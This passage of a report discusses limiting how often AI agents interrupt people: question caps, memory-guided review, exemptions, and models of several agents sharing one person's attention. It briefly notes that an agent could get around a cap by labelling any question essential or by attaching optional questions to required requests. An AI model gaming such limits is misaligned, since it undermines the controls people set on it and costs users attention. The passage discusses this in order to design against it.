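Without the memory, the review removed good and bad questions at similar rates and reduced the reward for the same amount of the employee's attention. The memory also helped prevent questions the employee had already answered, which are among the easiest to eliminate and probably among the most annoying. In telecom tasks with GPT-6-Astra, the rate of repeated questions about the customer's phone line was 36% with review alone, 18% when the reviewer could see more of the recent conversation, and 1% when it had the saved replies.

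Review can also block too many questions. Because it often treated the options on product pages as the shopper's preferences, 27% of shopping sessions ended without a question, compared with 11% under the cap alone. Zhang and colleagues then required a specific reason for each block: an earlier answer, a tool that would return the answer, or an explanation of why no answer would change what the agent did. In tests with three models, this raised the shopping reward from 40.0 to 45.2. But in development tests on retail support, the same rule appeared to lower the reward, so it needs testing on each kind of work.

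### Some models ask better questions

A question limit that suits one model may be too low for another. Without a limit, GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained 7.8 and 7.3 reward points per unit of attention cost by asking questions, while none of the other six models gained more than 3.3. The difference was especially large in telecom support, where GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

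Models that were good at the task didn't always ask good questions. Grok-4.3 earned the second-highest reward when models asked nothing, but it ranked sixth of eight in how efficiently it asked. When Zhang and colleagues valued each unit of attention at 3 reward points, the best limit was two or three questions for the three most efficient models and one for the other five. An agent that asks well should therefore be allowed more questions, although setting a separate limit for each model improved the combined measure of reward and attention only slightly, by less than one point.

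### Simulated users don't get tired

The simulated user, GPT-5.5, can answer a tenth question as attentively as the first, so the rewards in these tests don't reflect habituation. Real users might gain less from late questions than the simulation suggests, which would favour tighter budgets. But real users may also volunteer details, which changes how much a question is worth. When Zhang and colleagues used the benchmarks' original instructions for the simulated user, GPT-6-Astra's attention cost with no question limit fell by 47%. Memory-guided review had raised that model's reward by 11.7 points under a one-question budget, but with these instructions it lowered the reward by 2.5 points.

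The evidence on burden is also limited. Two annotators read finished conversations and didn't have to stop other work to answer questions. The percentages in the table refer to a judged score, so a 52% reduction in attention cost doesn't mean a user would save 52% of the time.

Budgets also worked less well outside customer service. On research tasks in which the user remembered clues to an answer, budgets of one to eight questions reduced attention cost by 16% and reward by 3.1 points on average. With each unit of attention valued at 3 reward points, that was slightly worse than no limit.

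### Setting the number

A team can choose its own limit by first letting the agent ask freely for a few weeks. The team can then see how useful the first, second and third questions were, using the same record of guesses and answers it uses to check its thresholds. The numbers below are invented and assume that C is 4 minutes and L is 40 minutes.

| Question in the job | Times asked | Answers that differed from the guess | Minutes saved on average | Minutes saved minus C |
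|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 40% | 16 | 12 |
| Second | 120 | 25% | 10 | 6 |
| Third | 60 | 15% | 6 | 2 |
| Fourth | 25 | 8% | 3.2 | −0.8 |

These figures suggest a limit of three questions. The 8% in the last row is only 2 answers out of 25, which is too few to be confident that a fourth question is a waste. The team should also make separate tables for different kinds of work, since a shopping request and a telecom fault need different numbers of questions.

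The cap compensates for agents that overrate their own questions and for users who have less attention left after each one. If the agent could estimate p accurately and users never tired, it wouldn't need a cap, because the break-even rule would reject the fourth question whenever it wasn't worth asking.

To check for habituation, the software can shuffle the options in multiple-choice questions. An attentive employee chooses Pacific time wherever it appears in the list. If people pick the first option more often late in the day than early, they have probably stopped reading, and the budget should be smaller even if the table suggests otherwise.

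The software has to enforce the cap on questions, since an instruction to ask sparingly had little effect. The agent should still be told the cap so that it can save its questions for what matters. Once it reaches the cap, it should make its best guess and report the assumption.

### Questions outside the budget

The team should exempt questions with a very high L from the budget, along with requests for approval of irreversible actions and requests for passwords or access that the agent can't work without. Otherwise, an agent that has used its budget on questions about fonts and column order couldn't ask whether to publish the company's accounts. If nobody answers a request for approval, the agent should leave that action undone and continue with other work.

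The exemptions need to be narrow, because exempt prompts also make people less attentive. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents limited to one optional question still made about 3.7 required requests per task. If the employee has to approve every file the agent opens, they may approve the email to the whole sales team just as quickly. Making the rare, serious prompts look different from the routine ones may help, though Vance and colleagues tested warnings whose design changed, not a separate design for serious ones.

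An agent shouldn't decide which of its questions are exempt from the budget, because it could label any question as essential. Zhang and colleagues had a separate model make this decision, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time. If a message combined a required request with an optional one, the whole message counted towards the budget, so an agent couldn't get around the limit by attaching optional questions to an identity check.

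### When the budget is too tight

The average quality of an agent's questions is a misleading guide to setting a limit, because it tends to rise as the limit gets stricter. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, limiting agents to one question raised the judged value of their questions by 9.2 points out of 100 but halved the benefit of asking. The score covers only the questions an agent asked, so it doesn't count the useful ones the limit ruled out.

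A better method is to record every question the cap blocks, along with the agent's guess, and send a random one in ten of those questions to the user anyway. With C at 4 and L at 40, if more than 10% of the user's answers differ from the agent's guesses, the blocked questions were worth asking on average and the budget should be larger.

Several other signs are easier to collect. The agent may pack more questions into each message, use up its allowance on small matters before important ones arise, or give up. In the customer-support tests with three GPT models, agents that kept trying to ask after reaching the limit eventually sent a fixed message saying they could make no further progress. The rate was 6.2% with a limit of one and 2.6% with a limit of three.

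Allowing more questions won't help an agent that doesn't know what to ask. The shoppers in these tests had about seven unstated requirements each, and agents with no limit learned only 31% of them. Agents limited to three questions learned 30%, and those limited to one learned 26%. If the agent keeps using the wrong time zone in the employee's report while it still has questions left, the team should improve how it chooses questions before raising the limit.

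## Sharing one person among several agents

A cap on each agent's questions offers little protection to someone who runs ten of them, because with an interruption budget of three each, they can still send thirty questions. Answering one agent also delays the others, a loss that can't occur with a single agent. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two coding agents that need the same person at the same moment. One is building the sales report and asks about the time zone. The other is programming an online checkout and asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. If the employee answers the time-zone question and returns to the budget memo, the checkout agent has to wait until the employee next checks for questions.

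### How many agents people run

Most people still run one agent at a time. Johnston and colleagues counted how many Codex agents each user ran at once in the week before 11 June 2026. About 67% of users on company accounts and 64% on personal accounts never ran two at once, and most of the rest never ran more than two. At OpenAI, which makes Codex, only 10.7% never ran more than one at once, and 28.6% ran five or more at some point. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that Claude Code users also mostly run one or two agents at a time.

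The Codex figures are each user's peak for the week, and an overlap of just over 30 seconds is enough to count. Someone who ran five agents at once for a minute is therefore counted the same as someone who does so all day. Total running time better reflects the usual load. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while those at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock.

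*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour that Anthropic's employees worked. According to Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the six hours include work by subagents, which an agent starts to help it. Subagents normally report to the agent that started them, so the ratio doesn't mean that each employee answers questions from six agents.

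In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, titled after one employee's description of the job, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that 80% of the elapsed time in sessions was spent waiting for a person. The share of sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

The 80% probably includes agents that had finished one job and were waiting for the next, and an idle agent does no harm if nobody needs its work yet. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The study also comes from a company that sells these agents, and it doesn't include the raw data.

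### Searching, working or asking

In the model that Wang and colleagues propose, each agent's task has one missing fact and some work that doesn't depend on it. Time passes in periods. In each period, an agent can search the records, do one unit of its other work, or wait. It can also send a question, which stays in the queue until the person answers it or the agent finds the answer and withdraws it. The person is available in any period with probability a and answers at most one question in that period. A central controller decides what every agent does and which question the person sees, and tries to minimise the total of four costs:

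| Cost | Symbol | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | w | In every period until the task is finished |
| Search | c | Each time the agent searches |
| Notification | κ (kappa) | Each time an agent sends a question, even if it later withdraws it |
| Answering | η (eta) | Each time the person answers |

These costs correspond roughly to the parts of C. The answering cost η is the time t that the person spends on the question, and κ covers the recovery time b × R and the extra errors. The delay cost w is a rate, so a more urgent task has a higher w. (The letters w and c had other meanings in earlier formulas.)

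Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer at all. If h is the initial chance that they do, and f is the chance that one search finds an answer that is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is:

h × f × (1 − f)ᵏ / (1 − h + h × (1 − f)ᵏ)

In the paper's example for a single agent, h is 60% and f is 50%. The agent has no other work, the person is available half the time, w and η are both 1, and a search costs 0.1. The agent should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if κ is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. The paper's appendix gives the exact boundaries:

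| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Ask now if κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.60 |
| 1 | 21% | 3.06 |
| 2 | 14% | 5.96 |
| 3 | 8% | 11.72 |
| 4 | 4% | 23.00 |

The time-zone question fits this example if one unit is a minute of the employee's time. At the earlier rate of 0.06 minutes for each minute of delay, a period lasts about 17 minutes. If the employee needs 15 seconds to get back into the memo, κ is 0.51 (0.15 for recovery and 0.36 for errors), and the agent should ask at once. If recovery takes 5 minutes, κ is 3.36, and the agent should search twice before asking. If we used the 25-minute return time instead of recovery time, κ would be 15.36 and the agent would search four times, which could take more than an hour.

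The agent can keep searching after it has asked. A successful search then saves the answering cost and the rest of the wait, which is 1/a periods on average, so another search is worthwhile while:

chance of success × (η + w / a) > c

In the example, the term in brackets is 1 + 1/0.5 = 3, so the agent should stop once the chance of success falls below 3.3%, which happens after five failures. The notification cost no longer matters because the agent has already incurred it.

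### Why other work can justify asking sooner

The costs in an example from Wang and colleagues show why an agent that still has the page to lay out may be better off asking before it searches. There is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and one search settles whether they do. The costs w, κ and η are all 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. The expected totals are:

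| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

When there is no other work, searching first takes one period and one search, which together count as 1.1. The search fails half the time, and the agent then sends a question (1), waits two periods on average (2) and gets an answer (1), which adds 4. The average total is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.1.

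If the agent also has one period of layout to do, that adds 0.5 to the cost of searching first but only 0.25 to the cost of asking first, because the answer may arrive during the layout.

Asking first is better here only because the agent can withdraw its question. If the employee isn't available, the agent searches, and half the time it finds the answer and withdraws the question. If the software didn't let the agent search after asking, asking first would cost 4.0, and the agent should search first. The option to withdraw therefore leads to more questions but lowers the total cost.

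However, the advantage is small, and the employee bears the added cost. Asking first finishes the report 0.75 periods sooner but raises the expected cost of notifications and answers from 1.0 to 1.75. If each period of delay cost 0.9 instead of 1, the agent should search first, so an agent that overstates its urgency even slightly will ask too soon.

Wang and colleagues found similar effects when they allowed repeated searches. Adding one unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they tried. Withdrawal lowered the total cost in every setting and raised the number of answers in 19% to 40% of them. They conclude that designers shouldn't judge an agent only by how rarely it asks.

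### The price of shared attention

When two agents share a person, their combined cost is usually higher than if each had a person to itself. Wang and colleagues call the difference the pairwise price of shared attention. It has a simple form when neither agent has other work and only the person can answer:

price = smaller of the two delay costs / a

Suppose the checkout has a delay cost of 4 per period because customers can't pay until it works, the sales report has a delay cost of 1 per period, and the employee is available half the time. The employee should answer the checkout question first. The sales report then waits two more periods on average (1/0.5), which adds a delay cost of 1 × 2 = 2. In the opposite order, the checkout would wait the two extra periods, adding 4 × 2 = 8.

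With more agents in the same position, the total is the sum over all pairs. A third task with a delay cost of 0.5 adds 1 for each of the two tasks ahead of it, raising the total from 2 to 4. The total grows much faster than the number of agents. If every task has a delay cost of 1, each pair adds 2, so the total is 2 for two agents (one pair), 20 for five (ten pairs), and 90 for ten (45 pairs).

These figures depend on the person answering only one question per period. An employee who answers both questions in two minutes delays the second by only one minute, which counts as 0.06 minutes at the earlier rate. The loss from waiting is substantial when people answer one question and leave, or when a single answer takes a long time, such as reviewing a 20-page plan while four other agents wait.

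### Why no fixed ranking is always best

When only the person can supply the answers, the best order is to answer the most urgent question first. When some answers might be in the records, the best order depends on which other questions are waiting. In the paper's example, the person is always available, one search settles whether the records contain an answer, and all costs except delay are small.

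| Task | Delay cost | Chance that the records contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for a total cost of 6.10 rather than 6.135. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, for a total cost of 7.36 rather than 7.65.

Answering B first is better because A's agent can search in the meantime, and three times out of four it finds its own answer, leaving the person free for C. If the person answers A first, B's agent searches instead and usually fails, so B and C both still need the person. Answering B first adds 0.035 to the combined cost of A and B but reduces C's cost by 0.325.

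A score calculated from each task alone can't produce both orders, because it would have to rank A above B in the first case and B above A in the second, although nothing about A or B has changed. But the wrong order raises the cost by only about 4% with three tasks and less than 1% with two, so a simple ranking may still be good enough.

### How much coordination saves

Calculating the best plan exactly takes too long with many agents. Wang and colleagues therefore solve the problem for each task alone and for each pair, then add the costs for all pairs to estimate the cost of any plan. In each period, their Pairwise Coordination Policy picks the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. They compared it with simpler rules in 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks.

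| Rule | Average cost above the best possible | Average saving from the pairwise policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |
| Plan for each agent as if it had its own person | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | – |

The pairwise policy's total cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of the three common rules. Very little of that reduction came from accounting for the agents' competing demands on one person's attention, because planning for each agent separately was already within 1.24% of the best possible cost. With three or four agents, it matters far more that each one sensibly weighs searching against asking.

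Coordination matters more with larger groups. In simulations, the pairwise policy's advantage over separate planning grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Separate planning makes agents ask too much because it ignores that a successful search frees the person to help the other agents.

Each simple rule also fails under different conditions. Always asking did only 6.3% worse than the best plan when the person was always available, but 60.1% worse when they were available a quarter of the time. Searching once before asking did badly when the person was always available, because it delayed questions the person could have answered immediately.

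### A trial with language models

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out procurement tasks through Codex. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could meet the delivery deadline, but it started without knowing the deadline. Until it found out, it could extract quotes and calculate prices. A search returned six documents, some outdated or about other purchases. A script played the manager. The researchers ran each policy on ten sets of four tasks in each of four settings.

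| Manager available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Separate planning | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in three settings and tied for the lowest in the other. Its clearest advantage over separate planning was in the last row, where agents using the pairwise policy made 3.6 searches and asked 3.0 questions per set, while agents planning separately made no searches and asked 4.0 questions.

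A search in that row cost 1.5 and had a 24% chance of success. If the agent has no other work left, success saves an average wait of four periods, plus 0.5 for an answer and 0.1 for a notification, for a total of 4.6. The search is then worth 0.24 × 4.6 = 1.1, which is less than the 1.5 it costs. If another agent is waiting behind it, success also saves that agent about four periods, so the search is worth 0.24 × 8.6 = 2.1, which is more than it costs.

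The average saving over separate planning in that row was 11.2%, but the standard deviation was 27.2% across only ten sets, so the trial alone can't rule out a true saving of zero. The model's prediction of 9.4% is better evidence. The agents made no mistakes in extracting quotes, calculating prices, choosing suppliers or judging documents, so the trial mostly confirms that the software followed the model. It doesn't show how a real manager would cope with the questions.

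### What the model assumes

The controller takes as inputs how likely each answer is to be in the records, how likely a search is to find it, and how often the person is available. Rough estimates usually raise the cost only a little, but when the researchers understated the person's availability by 0.2, separate planning did slightly better than the pairwise policy (0.53% above the best possible cost, compared with 0.74%). A team with poor data on when people are available may therefore gain nothing from the more elaborate pairwise policy.

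In the model, every answer and every successful search is correct, so it leaves out cases such as an employee misreading the time-zone question or an old report using the wrong time zone. Agents also never guess, though letting the sales report agent assume Pacific time and report the assumption would remove its question from the queue.

In the model, the notification cost is the same whether the employee is halfway through a paragraph or has just sent an email. The model therefore leaves out how resumption lag varies with the moment of interruption, and it can't be used to justify waiting for a breakpoint. The answering cost doesn't depend on the previous question either, though in practice two questions about the sales report are probably easier to answer in a row than one about the report and one about the checkout.

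Reviewing finished work also takes the employee's attention. Hochstein describes an estimate from the Anthropic study that one person would need 424 hours, more than twice the hours in a week, to read a week of agent output in engineering and research. If the employee has to review the checkout before answering the question about the time zone, the delay is likely to be much longer than any caused by the queue of questions.

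### Using the results without solving the model

The simplest improvement is to let an agent keep working and looking for the answer after it asks a question, and to remove the question as soon as it finds the answer. A team can do this without estimating any probabilities. If the agent finds the time zone in the company's code at 10:15, the employee shouldn't still see the question at 10:40.

Questions from all agents should go into one list instead of a separate window for each agent. Each entry should include the question, the work it is holding up, when the delay starts to matter, and whether the agent is still searching for the answer. The employee can begin with the questions that only a person can answer, starting with those where delay would do the most harm. If the answer to an urgent question is probably in the records, the question can wait briefly while the agent searches, up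 to a deadline, as in bounded deferral.

Agents shouldn't decide how urgent their own requests are. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein complained that agents ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for a bleeding finger. The list can instead order requests by the deadlines the employee set when assigning the work. Hochstein reports that some Anthropic staff have an agent that sorts other agents' requests. That agent would also need the deadlines to sort them well.

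Agents should search harder when the list of waiting questions is long. If no other agent is waiting, the sales report agent may as well ask after one quick look through the records, since extra searching mostly wastes time when the person is at their desk. If five questions are waiting, it should also check last year's report and the accounting code, because finding the answer helps the other agents too.

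Someone who checks in for ten minutes can often answer several questions, so agents should have theirs ready in one list by then. The list can group questions by project so that the person doesn't have to switch repeatedly between, say, the checkout and the sales report. But a question should come first if a customer can't pay until someone answers it.

The number of agents needs a limit too. Anthropic advises engineers to start with two or three parallel sessions and add more only while they can keep up with reviewing the work. If ten agents each ask one question an hour, the employee loses roughly 15 minutes of every hour to questions alone when C is 1.51 minutes, and about 44 minutes when C is 4.36. At the higher value, an eleventh agent would leave the employee about 12 minutes an hour for both the budget memo and reviewing the agents' work.
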